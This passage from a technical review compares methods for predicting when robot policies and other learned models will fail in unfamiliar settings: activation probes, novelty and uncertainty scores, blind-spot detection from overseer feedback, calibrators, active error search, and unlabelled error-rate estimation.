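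Whole-rollout scores can also be misleading because of when simulators end a rollout. LIBERO stops a rollout as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failed rollout continues to the time limit. A detector that only counted steps would separate the two perfectly. *SAFE* prevents this by scoring every LIBERO rollout only up to the length of the shortest one for the same task. Huang and colleagues don't describe a similar correction, and their detector receives the elapsed time as an input, so the figures of 0.99 may partly reflect rollout length.

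The first-quarter scores may have a milder version of the same problem. If a failed rollout runs to a 400-step time limit, its first quarter has 100 steps, while the first quarter of a success that took 200 steps has 50. The extra steps give the failed rollout more chances to reach a high score. This could help all the detectors, including SAFE-MLP, whose score grows over time, so it casts more doubt on the absolute figures than on ActProbe's lead.

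### What ActProbe's transfer depends on

ActProbe's success on new tasks depends partly on the task description. Huang and colleagues trained a separate detector on each of five categories of household task, then changed the description. Averaged over the categories, AUROC in the first quarter was 0.77 with the correct description and 0.75 with the description of another task in the same category. With no description it was 0.67, about the same as SAFE-MLP's 0.66. With a description from a different category it fell to 0.57 on average and to 0.40, worse than guessing, for tasks involving a coffee machine. A description unlike any in the labelled data could therefore make the detector less accurate than no description would.

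The variety of the training tasks also mattered. When Huang and colleagues trained detectors on one category of task and tested them on another, the detectors did best if they were trained on pick-and-place tasks, turning appliances on or off, or opening doors and drawers. They attribute this to the wider range of failures in these categories. Similarly, the trivia probes transferred more reliably than probes trained on narrower sets of questions.

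A detector trained on GR00T's rollouts also worked to some extent on π0.5 without retraining, with an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.70 in six categories. SAFE's detectors are harder to transfer between policies because each policy has its own activation space.

Transfer from simulation to a real robot was much less successful. Huang and colleagues applied detectors trained in RoboCasa to 24 rollouts in which a humanoid robot had to pick up a pear or a milk carton. They counted a detector as correct if it raised an alarm during a failure or raised none during a success. ActProbe was correct 11 times, SAFE-MLP five times and a simple action-consistency score once. For any mix of successes and failures, either always raising an alarm or never raising one would have been correct at least 12 times. None of the three detectors would have been useful as an alarm in this test, though they may have ranked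 the rollouts better than these counts suggest, because the alarm thresholds came entirely from simulation.

### Learning from successes alone

Some detectors train only on successful rollouts and flag runs that differ from them as possible failures, so they don't need an example of each kind of failure. But runs of a new task also differ from those rollouts, even when the robot performs the task well.

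FAIL-Detect, the system that Xu and colleagues developed, learns a score from successful demonstrations and then sets an alarm threshold using further successful rollouts. They compared several scores, including one based on random network distillation. This method uses two neural networks. The target network, *g*, has random weights that never change, so it turns each observation *O* into an arbitrary list of numbers. The predictor network, *f*, learns to reproduce these numbers on data from successful rollouts. The novelty score is the difference between their outputs:

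*s*(*O*) = ‖*f*(*O*) − *g*(*O*)‖.

The target's outputs follow no meaningful rule, so the predictor usually reproduces them well only for observations similar to its training data. A large difference between the two outputs suggests that the observation is unfamiliar. Xu and colleagues' version uses the planned actions as well as the observations.

Their own score, logpZO, uses a network that learns to convert familiar observations into random noise from a standard bell curve. An unfamiliar observation tends to produce values far from the curve's centre, and the score is the squared distance from that centre.

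The best score in each test averaged about 76% balanced accuracy in simulation and 74% on real robots. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raise no alarm, so guessing gives 50%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because a developer would have to choose a score in advance, without knowing which would do best.

### When success looks abnormal

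Xu and colleagues also tested their detectors in changed scenes. In simulation, they raised the camera by 10 cm partway through a rollout, as if something had bumped it. Thresholds set in the original scene still worked well. On real robots, they changed the objects, for example by crumpling a towel that the robot had to fold and placing an unfamiliar spatula beside it. With the original thresholds, most detectors flagged most rollouts, and in some cases nearly all the successful ones. The robot still folded the towel correctly in 58% of rollouts in the changed scene, so many of these alarms were false.

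The researchers note that the successful rollouts in changed scenes were often slow or jerky, and suggest that some should perhaps count as failures. That would be reasonable if developers cared about how well the robot moved as well as the outcome, but the test labelled these rollouts as successes. Setting new thresholds from successful rollouts in the changed scene reduced the problem, but someone has to identify those successes, which is a form of feedback.

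FIPER, the monitor in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, tries to distinguish harmless novelty from failure using two scores. The first uses random network distillation to measure how unfamiliar the policy's internal summary of its observations is. This summary should leave out visual details that don't affect the robot's actions. The second score measures how uncertain the policy is about what to do next. FIPER raises an alarm only when both scores exceed their thresholds over a short period.

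To measure uncertainty, FIPER has the policy generate a batch of alternative action chunks for the same observation. It divides the space of possible robot positions into cells and calculates the share *p_c* of the planned positions that fall in each cell *c*. The entropy for one future step is

*E* = −Σ_*c* *p_c* log₂ *p_c*,

and FIPER adds this up over the steps in the chunk. Suppose half of 32 plans pass an obstacle closely on the left and half closely on the right, filling one cell on each side. The entropy is 1 bit, however far apart the two routes are. If the plans are spread evenly over eight cells, the entropy is 3 bits. A measure of the distance between plans could treat the first case as highly uncertain, although either route may be fine.

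The table gives results averaged over three simulated and two real tasks. Each row uses the settings that worked best for it on these tasks, so performance on other tasks could be worse.

| Condition for an alarm | Failures caught | Successes without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar observations | 89% | 45% |
| Uncertain actions | 92% | 56% |
| Both | 92% | 65% |
| Either | 93% | 43% |

Requiring both signs reduced false alarms without missing more failures, but the monitor still flagged 35% of successful rollouts.

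The FIPER paper also tested the novelty objection more directly. It compared successful rollouts in changed scenes, such as ones with different-sized blocks, with failed rollouts in familiar scenes. A score that measured only novelty would be higher for the successes, but on average both of FIPER's scores were higher for the failures. The scores therefore contain some information about failure beyond novelty. However, every policy in the experiments performed a single task, and changing the size of a block is a much smaller step than giving the robot a different task.

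Novelty can also be invisible at first. One real robot had to fold a rope into a pretzel shape, and the researchers sometimes twisted the rope around its own axis beforehand. The first images looked normal, but the rope sprang back after the robot put it down. An image-based detector can respond to the twist only once its effects appear.

### Sentinel and changes of plan

Sentinel also needs no labelled failures, and *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* describes it as needing no task-specific supervision either. Sentinel was introduced in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) and combines two monitors. One, called STAC, has the policy generate many action chunks at each step and measures how much their distribution has changed since the previous step. The other uses a vision-language model, which can interpret images and text, to check whether the robot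 is making progress. This second monitor is useful because STAC could miss a robot that moves smoothly and consistently while doing the wrong thing.

In FIPER's tests, STAC caught 52% of failures and raised no alarm on 83% of successes. It had particular trouble with tasks that allow several good approaches. Before a robot commits to passing an obstacle on the left or the right, its sampled plans include both routes. Once it commits to the left, the plans for the right disappear, and STAC can misclassify this change as erratic behaviour.

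STAC is also slow when it uses many samples. With 256 chunks per step, it took 1.45 seconds in Xu and colleagues' tests, compared with about 0.04 seconds for logpZO. In nearly all their simulated tests, STAC detected failures only after a successful rollout would usually have finished. These comparisons left out the vision-language monitor, so they don't measure how well Sentinel works as a whole.

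### Which signals carry over to new tasks

*SAFE* has the broadest comparison, with many kinds of signal tested on the same held-out tasks. The real-robot columns are all for π0-FAST. The simulated averages cover two to four combinations of policy and simulator, because some signals don't apply to every policy.

| Signal | Simulation, labelled tasks | Simulation, held-out tasks | Real robot, labelled tasks | Real robot, held-out tasks |
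|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, SAFE-MLP | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Similarity to stored activations | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| logpZO | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Random network distillation | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Spread of ten sampled actions | 0.71 | 0.71 | – | – |
| Consistency of successive plans | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Probability of the least likely action token | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.49 |

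Familiarity signals depend heavily on the labelled tasks. Both logpZO and random network distillation lost about nine points in simulation and performed close to chance on the real robot's held-out tasks. SAFE had given both methods extra help by fitting one model to successful rollouts and another to failed ones, and scoring each new case by the difference between the two. Trained probes kept more of their accuracy, so a detector seems to learn something from labelled failures beyond what is familiar.

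In simulation, signals based on planned movements predicted failure almost as well on held-out tasks as on seen ones. These signals measure the policy's current behaviour and don't compare its surroundings with those in earlier rollouts. Action uncertainty may be able to replace failure labels in some settings. Huang and colleagues used a reproduction of FIPER as an action-sampling baseline for π0.5. In the first quarter of the rollout, it had an AUROC of 0.71 on held-out tasks, compared with 0.72 for ActProbe, which had learned from labelled failures.

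The policy's own confidence, measured by the probability of its action tokens, was nearly useless for predicting failure on the real robot and only slightly better in simulation. This is the closest robot equivalent of sequence probability, which worked well for language models' short answers.

Plan consistency failed on the real robot even for labelled tasks. Its AUROC of 0.38 on held-out tasks means that successful rollouts usually looked less consistent than failed ones, possibly because some of the failures involved freezing. A frozen robot can keep issuing the same small commands, which makes its plans perfectly consistent. ActProbe's network could learn that unusually small or steady commands predict failure, but only if its labelled failures include robots that freeze.

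## How does the way feedback is collected change what the predictor learns?

How feedback is collected determines which situations get labels, and this can affect a failure predictor more than moving from labelled to unlabelled situations does. In one simple game, a predictor was almost perfect on unlabelled states when an overseer had judged the agent in randomly chosen states, but poor when the overseer had supervised the agent as it played. Feedback from other datasets or deliberately altered scenes can also help, but the gains are smaller and depend on what the developers add.

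### Blind spots

Ramakrishnan and colleagues raised this question about agents in the study with the driving agent and the ambulance. Their agents learn in a simulator and then act in a "real" world, which in the experiments is a second simulation with an important feature the agents can't perceive.

Let *π*(*u*) be the action the agent has learned for a state *u* as it perceives it. An overseer judges actions in real states, with *A*(*s*, *a*) = 1 if action *a* is unacceptable in real state *s* and 0 if it is acceptable. The perceived state *u* is a blind spot if

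*A*(*s*, *π*(*u*)) = 1 for at least one real state *s* that looks like *u* to the agent.

Suppose an ambulance and a large white van look the same to the driving agent. That view of the road is a blind spot even if nearly all such vehicles are vans and driving on is usually right. So even a predictor that identified every blind spot correctly would raise many false alarms.

As in the ambulance example, the method assumes that blind spots correlate with features the agent perceives. This assumption holds by design in the game Catcher, where the agent moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. All fruit is good in the simulator, but in the modified game some fruit on the right-hand side is bad, and the agent loses 100 points for being directly under it. The agent can't perceive the kind of fruit, but it can perceive the positions of the fruit and the paddle, so it can learn that the right-hand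 side is risky.

### From noisy labels to a predictor

An unacceptable action proves that a state is a blind spot, but an acceptable one may only mean that the fruit was good that time. Suppose a fifth of perceived states are blind spots, and bad fruit appears in a fifth of visits to each of them. The chance that a state is a blind spot then falls from 20% to 14% after two acceptable labels, and to 2.6% after ten.

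Demonstrations add another kind of noise. If the overseer plays the game while the agent watches, the agent can check whether it would have acted differently. But a different action isn't necessarily wrong, since several actions may be acceptable in the same state.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues combine the labels for each state with the Dawid–Skene algorithm, a method for estimating true labels from unreliable ones:

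1. Start with the share of "unacceptable" labels in each state as the estimated probability that it is a blind spot.
2. Use these estimates to calculate the overall share of blind spots, and how often blind spots and safe states receive each label.
3. Use those rates to estimate each state's probability again, and repeat until the estimates settle.

When the overseer judges the agent's own actions, the algorithm can also use the fact that safe states never receive an "unacceptable" label. A simple majority vote performed worse in most of the tests. It would classify a state as safe after nine acceptable labels and one unacceptable one, even though the one unacceptable label proves it isn't.

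A random forest, which combines many decision trees, then learns to predict blind spots from the features the agent perceives. Because blind spots are rare, the method repeats examples of them in the training data. It sets the alarm threshold so that the share of states it flags matches the estimated share that are blind spots.

### Random feedback and supervised play

The study compares five ways of collecting feedback. In two, the overseer is given randomly chosen states and either judges the agent's action or demonstrates its own. In two others, the overseer demonstrates whole games, with or without a later review of the moves where the agent would have acted differently. In the fifth, the agent plays and the overseer corrects unacceptable actions as they occur.

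The table gives results for Catcher as F1 scores. F1 combines precision *P*, the share of flagged states that are blind spots, with recall *R*, the share of blind spots that the predictor flags:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

A strict overseer accepts only the best action, while a lenient one rejects only serious mistakes.

| Feedback | Strict, labelled states | Strict, unlabelled states | Lenient, labelled states | Lenient, unlabelled states |
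|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random states, agent's action judged | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.825 | 0.700 |
| Random states, overseer's action shown | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.837 | 0.833 |
| Demonstrations with review | 0.476 | 0.453 | 0.084 | 0.152 |
| Demonstrations without review | 0.487 | 0.477 | 0.209 | 0.274 |
| Corrections | 0.478 | 0.461 | 0.636 | 0.520 |

With a strict overseer, scores on labelled and unlabelled states are almost the same in every row. The predictors trained on demonstrations or corrections misjudge even the states for which they have labels, so extrapolation is not the main difficulty. The random forest and the available features are clearly good enough, because random feedback gives scores above 0.99.

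The problem comes from which states the overseer's play reaches and how often. An agent trained only on good fruit moves towards every fruit, so in use it often gets close to bad fruit, but an expert demonstrator stays away from bad fruit. A strict corrector redirects the agent as soon as it departs from the best action, so corrections label much the same states as demonstrations do. A lenient corrector intervenes only when the agent is in serious danger, so the agent gets closer to bad fruit and the labels are more informative. This is why corrections do much better than demonstrations in the lenient columns.

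The game has only three perceived features, and when feedback comes from random states, the unlabelled states are probably scattered among the labelled ones. The scores above 0.99 are therefore not evidence of long-range extrapolation either. Ramakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that random feedback is unrealistic, because people normally give feedback while they or the agent are acting.

### When more accurate labels do harm

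Reviewing the demonstrations makes the labels more accurate by removing "unacceptable" labels from states where the agent's action differed from the demonstrator's but was fine. But with a lenient overseer, the review lowered F1 on unlabelled states from 0.274 to 0.152. The demonstrations contained few serious mistakes, so the review left too few examples of blind spots to learn from.

The effect on the agent's behaviour was larger in the study's second game, a version of Flappy Bird. The bird must fly low near copper pipes and high near steel ones, but the agent has no information about the material. Whenever the predictor flags a state, the agent asks the overseer what to do. The table gives the average reward and how often the agent asked.

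| Agent | Strict, reward | Strict, asks | Lenient, reward | Lenient, asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 12.7 | 100% | 12.7 | 100% |
| Never asks | −318.8 | 0% | −316.2 | 0% |
| Demonstrations with review | −151.2 | 25% | −373.5 | 5% |
| Demonstrations without review | −197.8 | 20% | −186.5 | 23% |
| Corrections | −147.2 | 21% | −125.4 | 14% |

With a lenient overseer and reviewed demonstrations, the agent did worse than one that never asked for help. The review had marked the early states of the game as safe, so the agent didn't ask for help there. It flew high and reached dangerous states that no demonstration had included. Without the review, the predictor treated every disagreement with the demonstrator as a warning. Many of those warnings were unnecessary, but they made the agent ask for help early, which kept it out of danger.

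Corrections gave the best rewards in this game, but those rewards were still far below the reward for always asking. The predictors give equal weight to missed blind spots and unnecessary questions, so a lower threshold would suit an agent for which mistakes are much worse than unnecessary questions.

### Imperfect demonstrators and missing labels

An expert's demonstrations can be less useful than those of a less consistent player. In *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2020) replaced the expert in the game Catcher with a demonstrator that chose at random among acceptable actions. The predictor's AUROC rose from 0.6 to 0.96.

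The improvement came from the step that combines labels. On the left side of the game, where all fruit is good, the expert and the agent always chose the same action, but in safe states on the right side they sometimes differed. The Dawid–Skene algorithm sorts states into two groups, and it separated the states with no disagreements from all the others. This put many safe states in the same group as the blind spots, so it classified only 48% of states correctly. In every safe state, the random demonstrator disagreed with the agent some of the time. This made the safe states more alike and the blind spots easier to distinguish by their higher rate of disagreement, and accuracy rose to 93%.

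The agent's reward nevertheless fell from 44.9 to −9.7 with the more varied demonstrations, because the algorithm underestimated the share of blind spots. This made the threshold too high, so the agent asked for help in 15% of states instead of 29%. When the researchers supplied the true share, the varied demonstrations led to a much higher reward than the expert ones. In practice nobody would know that share, so they also tried taking a third of the labels from expert demonstrations, to set the threshold, and the rest from varied ones, to rank the states. This worked much better than varied demonstrations alone.

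They also tried to fill the gap that corrections leave. When the overseer stops the agent, a learned model of the game's dynamics predicts which states the agent would have reached next, and the method marks those as unacceptable too. The agent then performed about as well as if its training data had included uncorrected games, in which it reached the dangerous states. But this makes the predictor depend on a second model that must also be accurate in unvisited states. That is easy in Catcher, because fruit falls straight down at a constant speed.

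### Learning which features are missing

Feedback can also help identify the cause of errors. In *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2019), the agent can perceive the relevant feature but has learned to ignore it because it made no difference in the simulator. The method fits a simple model to a person's demonstrations to find the features that predict the person's actions. It then removes any that add nothing to the features the agent already uses. When the person and the agent choose different actions, the method labels the state an agent blind spot if one of the remaining features is present, and attributes the difference to human error if none is.

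This filter makes the predictor more selective than a novelty detector, which would flag a difference in tree colour between the simulator and the real world even if it didn't affect how anyone should drive. The method also builds a predictor of the person's own blind spots from the simulator data, so that either the person or the machine can take control, depending on which is less likely to err. The method can only learn about features that affect the person's choices during the demonstrations, so it can't learn about ambulances unless they appear in at least some of them.

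*A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2021) presents a model that directly infers which features an agent cannot perceive. The model calculates how well each possible combination of missing features, paired with different rates of random mistakes, explains the agent's actions. In one test, an agent was meant to collect green objects and avoid red ones on a 10-by-10 grid, but it could not tell the colours apart and acted at random 10% of the time. After 100 observed actions, the model gave 70% probability to the correct answer, that the agent perceived the objects' positions but not their colours.

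Such an explanation could support predictions far from the observed cases, because an agent that can't distinguish colours will err wherever colour determines the right action. However, the method requires an observer who already knows all the relevant features and the best action in every state. The model also overestimated the rate of random actions, giving 40% as the most likely value when the true rate was 10%. Including that rate in the model still helped. When the agent acted at random 30% of the time, a version that assumed almost no random actions wrongly counted some of them as evidence of further blind spots.

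### Labels from another unfamiliar dataset

Developers who can't get feedback from the new setting may have some from a different unfamiliar one. Kamath and colleagues tested whether this feedback helps their Wikipedia-trained reading-comprehension model decide when to abstain. They took failure labels from one of five other datasets and unfamiliar test questions from another of the five, which gave 20 pairs. Each test mixed the unfamiliar questions with an equal number from Wikipedia.

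Their failure predictor, which they call a calibrator, is a random forest with seven inputs: the length of the passage, the length of the model's answer and the model's five highest answer probabilities. They trained one version on 3,200 labelled Wikipedia questions and another on 1,600 of these plus 1,600 from the foreign dataset. Some versions also use dropout, running the model 30 times with random parts switched off. The table shows how many questions the system could answer while keeping 80% or 90% of its answers correct.

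| Score used to decide when to answer | Source of failure labels | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's top probability | None | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Calibrator | Wikipedia | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator | Wikipedia and a foreign dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Average probability with dropout | None | 57.5% | 29.6% |
| Calibrator with dropout | Wikipedia | 58.4% | 34.3% |
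| Calibrator with dropout | Wikipedia and a foreign dataset | 60.0% | 35.0% |
| Perfect ordering | – | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The calibrator with foreign labels raised coverage at 80% accuracy by 7.8 percentage points over the model's own confidence. Training on familiar questions alone accounts for 5.4 of those points, and replacing half of the labels with foreign ones accounts for the other 2.4. A perfect ordering would reach 74.9% coverage, because the model answers about 60% of the test questions correctly, and 60 correct out of 75 answered is 80%. The calibrator therefore closed just under a third of the gap to a perfect ordering.

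Averaging over 30 dropout runs did slightly better at 80% accuracy than the calibrator with foreign labels. It needed no failure labels, but it took 30 times as much computation per question. Adding a calibrator to dropout still helped, but the foreign labels then improved the result by only 1.6 points.

In further tests, the calibrator outperformed the model's own confidence when Wikipedia questions were mixed with questions from the unfamiliar dataset, but it had almost no advantage when all the questions came from either source alone. It therefore seems mainly to have corrected the model's overconfidence on unfamiliar questions, rather than to have found errors within either group. Removing passage length, an important input, reduced coverage at 80% accuracy from 56.1% to 51.7%. Because typical lengths differ between datasets, the calibrator may have used length partly to recognize unfamiliar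 material.

The gain depended on the foreign dataset. TriviaQA and SearchQA, which both pair trivia questions with passages from web pages, each helped with the other, and news articles helped with both. No dataset helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require the model to combine several facts. Kamath and colleagues used one foreign dataset at a time, and the ProbeDrift results on varied training data suggest that using several might have worked better.

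Some of the calibrator's apparent mistakes were mistakes in the labels. When the foreign dataset was news articles and the test was TriviaQA, the researchers inspected 100 answers that were marked wrong despite the calibrator's high confidence. Of these, 62% were valid alternatives or differed slightly in wording from the reference answer.

When developers can get labels from the actual new setting, they are better used to train the model itself than to train a calibrator. Kamath and colleagues found that adding such examples to a question-answering model's training data reduced the average error rate over all levels of coverage to 16.4%, compared with 17.9% when they used the examples to train a calibrator. When the examples came from a different unfamiliar dataset, training the calibrator worked better.

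### Re-running robots in altered scenes

Robot developers can create unfamiliar situations instead of waiting for them. Rajaprakash and colleagues do this with contrast sets, which are small, deliberate changes to familiar cases. In simulation, they add an irrelevant object to the scene or reword the instruction without changing the task, for example from "pick up the black bowl" to "lift the black bowl". On a real robot, they also change the background and combine visual changes with new wording.

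The robot then attempts the task again under the new conditions. Its movements and the outcome may both change, so the original label can't be reused. In simulation, the researchers discard a new training rollout if the gripper's path is nearly identical to that of an existing one. They train an activation probe like SAFE's on the remaining rollouts and set the probe's alarm thresholds using a separate group of rollouts.

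The table compares SAFECAST with a SAFE detector that has no altered rollouts. The simulated tests cover 2,406 altered rollouts per policy, and the real tests include both new tasks and altered scenes. The F1 scores are for detecting failed rollouts and are averaged over nine alarm settings, from cautious to permissive. The last two columns give what the paper calls ROC-AUC.

| Policy and setting | Always alarm, F1 | SAFE, F1 | SAFECAST, F1 | SAFE, area | SAFECAST, area |
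|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| π0, real robot | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

SAFECAST did better than SAFE in every row on both measures. The increase in area was statistically significant in three of the four settings, but not in OpenVLA, where the increase was largest.

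Rajaprakash and colleagues calculate the area only over the range of false-alarm rates that their tested settings produce, whereas an ordinary AUROC covers every possible threshold. If the most sensitive setting raises an alarm on 40% of successful rollouts, the area can't exceed 0.40, however well the detector ranks the rollouts. A detector that always raises an alarm produces a single point on the graph and has an area of zero. An area of 0.38 therefore doesn't mean that a detector is worse than guessing, and these areas can't be compared with the AUROCs reported for SAFE elsewhere.

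This measure also depends on how the thresholds are set. Setting them with altered rollouts, without retraining the probe, raised the area for π0 in simulation from 0.33 to 0.44. The probe's scores didn't change, so the increase isn't evidence that it learned to recognize failures better.

The F1 scores have a different weakness, because a detector that always raises an alarm can still score well. If a share *q* of rollouts fail, its precision is *q* and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 2*q*/(1 + *q*). For π0 on the real robot, a failure rate of 58% gives this permanent alarm an F1 of 0.73. SAFECAST averaged 0.54, and even its most sensitive setting reached only 0.67. A permanent alarm is useless for deciding which rollouts to stop, and a lower F1 doesn't show that a detector is any more useful. For π0-FAST, SAFECAST's F1 was only 0.04 higher than the permanent alarm's.

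Some of the improvement may come simply from having more labels, and the comparison doesn't show how much comes from the alterations themselves. For π0 on the real robot, the altered scenes increased the training set from 44 rollouts to 76. In simulation, where π0 rarely failed in the original scenes, they increased the number of failures in the training set from 16 to 31. Altered scenes are useful for producing failures that are rare in ordinary operation.

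Adding more kinds of change did not reliably help. Rajaprakash and colleagues tried different lighting, coloured and marble tabletops, passive sentences and instructions with negations. Pooling these changes generally gave worse results than using only extra objects and simple rewordings, although it improved the area for π0. Combining visual changes with rewordings gave the best F1 for both simulated policies, but for π0 it reduced the area to 0.28, from 0.47 with visual changes alone. The researchers warn that detection may still get worse when a robot encounters changes unlike any in the contrast sets.

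Simulated feedback is easier to collect than real feedback and can replace some of it. A probe trained entirely in simulation, with thresholds set from altered real rollouts, had an average F1 of 0.52 on the real robot, compared with 0.48 for a probe trained on the smaller set of real rollouts.

### Choosing where to ask next

The methods described so far fix the sources of feedback in advance. An active search instead uses each label to decide which case to check next. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, use this approach to find a classifier's confident errors, which its confidence can't reveal. In their example, a classifier trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats may learn to rely on colour and confidently call a white dog a cat.

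The search begins with a pool of unlabelled cases that the classifier has confidently assigned to one class, such as "cat". It first divides the pool into groups with similar features and similar confidence. It then treats the choice of group as a bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. At each step, it picks the group with the highest value of

*ū* + √(2 log *N* / *n*),

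where *ū* is the average payoff from the group so far, *n* is the number of cases checked in it and *N* is the total number checked. Each error found counts as 1, minus a charge for the cost of labelling. The second term favours groups that the search has hardly tried. The full method also gives less weight to old results from a group, because checking cases without replacement changes the share of errors left in it.

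Suppose the search has found three errors among ten cases in group A and none among two in group B, and labelling is free. Group A's value is 0.30 + 0.70 = 1.00 and group B's is 0 + 1.58 = 1.58, so the search tries B again. If B keeps producing no errors, the search returns to A once it has tried six cases from B in total.

In an experiment with 25,000 pictures of cats and dogs, the search checked many white and brown dogs, which were missing from the training data, and fewer white cats, which were included. It collected a higher total payoff than random checking or checking the least confident cases. It also beat two methods that chose the cases farthest from the classifier's training data, even though the search had no access to that data.

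The search works only if errors cluster and the available features can separate the clusters. Lakkaraju and colleagues note that without informative features, no algorithm can do better than blind search. This resembles the assumption about blind spots in Catcher. The search also can't find errors outside its pool, so if the pool has no pictures of white dogs, it won't reveal that the classifier fails on them. Errors in which the classifier confidently gives another answer, such as "dog", require a separate search.

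The method is harder to apply to agents. Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out that the states an agent reaches depend on its own actions or its overseer's, and that several actions may be acceptable in one state. An overseer can't always put a robot in every state the search selects.

A more recent method, *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), avoids the fixed pool by using one language model to write new questions for another. It starts with questions from an existing benchmark and builds a tree in which each new question is based on an earlier one. Some new questions cover topics unlike those already tried, while others make small changes to a promising question, such as replacing a name. The search uses a formula similar to the bandit rule to focus on questions whose variants often cause errors, while still trying neglected ones.

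The question writer can search the web and run code to establish the correct answer. The system then groups the errors by both question and kind of mistake. It compares failures at the edge of each group with similar questions the model answered correctly, which helps describe where the weakness ends.

Starting from MMLU questions, the search produced error rates of 38% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 86% for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The search is designed to return to topics where it has found errors, so these rates don't estimate how often the models fail in ordinary use. A failure predictor trained on these labels without correction could therefore overestimate risk.

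ProbeLLM can find failures on questions that no benchmark contains, but only if its question writer produces them and their answers can be verified. It uses only questions with definite correct answers, to avoid mistaking faulty tests for failures. It therefore can't find bad advice or poor judgement on questions that have no agreed answer.

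## Can the failure rate in a new setting be estimated without labelling failures there?

Developers can estimate the failure rate in a new setting without labelling any failures there, and such estimates have often been within a few percentage points of the truth. But they can also be far too optimistic, and it may be impossible to tell this from the unlabelled data. A hospital considering the delivery robot needs an estimate before the robot arrives, for example to decide how many staff must be available to rescue it. Alarms during individual deliveries come too late for that decision.

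A predictor can estimate the failure rate correctly even when every warning it gives is wrong. If the robot fails on 20 of 100 deliveries and the predictor flags 20 others, the share flagged still equals the failure rate. In a new setting, missed failures and false alarms may no longer cancel out. Garg and colleagues proved that no method of estimating the rate without new labels works for every kind of shift, so each method relies on some assumption about the new setting.

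### Counting low-confidence cases

Garg and colleagues' own method, Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), estimates a classifier's error rate from its confidence in four steps:

1. Run the classifier on labelled cases that it did not train on, and measure its error rate.
2. Find the threshold at which the share of these cases with lower confidence equals the error rate.
3. Run the classifier on unlabelled cases from the new setting.
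4. Take the share of these cases with confidence below the threshold as the estimated error rate.

Suppose the classifier is wrong on 100 of 1,000 labelled cases. The threshold is 0.62 if exactly 100 of those 1,000 cases have a confidence below it. If 250 of 1,000 cases from the new setting have a confidence below the threshold, the estimated error rate there is 25%. The table shows two invented settings that would both give this estimate.

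| | Labelled setting | New setting 1 | New setting 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold, wrong | 60 | 175 | 175 |
| Below the threshold, right | 40 | 75 | 75 |
| Above the threshold, wrong | 40 | 75 | 225 |
| Above the threshold, right | 860 | 675 | 525 |
| Estimated error rate | 10% | 25% | 25% |
| True error rate | 10% | 25% | 40% |

The threshold is set so that, in the labelled setting, the number of correct answers below it equals the number of errors above it (40 each). The estimate for a new setting is exact only if those two numbers are equal there too. In new setting 2, the classifier makes 150 more errors with high confidence, perhaps because it gives familiar names to unfamiliar animals. The confidence scores could still be identical in both new settings.

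*On Orderings of Probability Vectors and Unsupervised Performance Estimation* (Maaz, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) proves that the estimate depends only on how the score orders the cases. Rescaling confidence the same way in both settings therefore does not change the estimate if it preserves the order. Temperature scaling can change the order, and it usually improved the estimates in Garg and colleagues' tests.

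Those tests date from 2022 and used classifiers much smaller than today's leading models. On newly collected ImageNet photographs, ATC's estimates were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for averaging the classifier's confidence. ATC did worst when familiar classes contained new kinds of members, like the ape breed missing from the training data. On one dataset of non-living objects, its average error was 18.3 points for new kinds of object and 10.3 points for other changes to the images.

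### Agreement between models

Another approach compares the answers of several models. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, build on an earlier finding by Miller and colleagues about models tested on both familiar and shifted data. On many benchmarks, a model's accuracy on the familiar data almost determines its accuracy on the shifted data. The points for different models fall on a straight line after a probit transformation, Φ⁻¹, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%:

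Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = *a* · Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + *b*.

Finding *a* and *b* this way requires labels from the new setting. Baek and colleagues found that the agreement between pairs of neural networks, meaning the share of cases on which both give the same answer, usually follows nearly the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a developer can fit the line to the agreements and use it to estimate a model's accuracy in the new setting from its accuracy in the familiar one.

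For CIFAR-10 images with added fog, the agreement line has *a* = 0.870 and *b* = −0.239. A model with 90% accuracy on ordinary images has a probit value of 1.28. The line converts this to 0.88, which corresponds to 81% accuracy. The line fitted to the models' true accuracies gives 80%.

Baek and colleagues' best version of the method had an average error between 0.3 and 3.9 points on eight shifts where the agreements fell close to a line. ATC did nearly as well on most of these. On tissue scans from a new hospital and wildlife photographs from new locations, both the agreements and the accuracies were widely scattered. The method's average error was 5.5 points on the scans and 5.0 on the photographs, while ATC's was about 12 on both.

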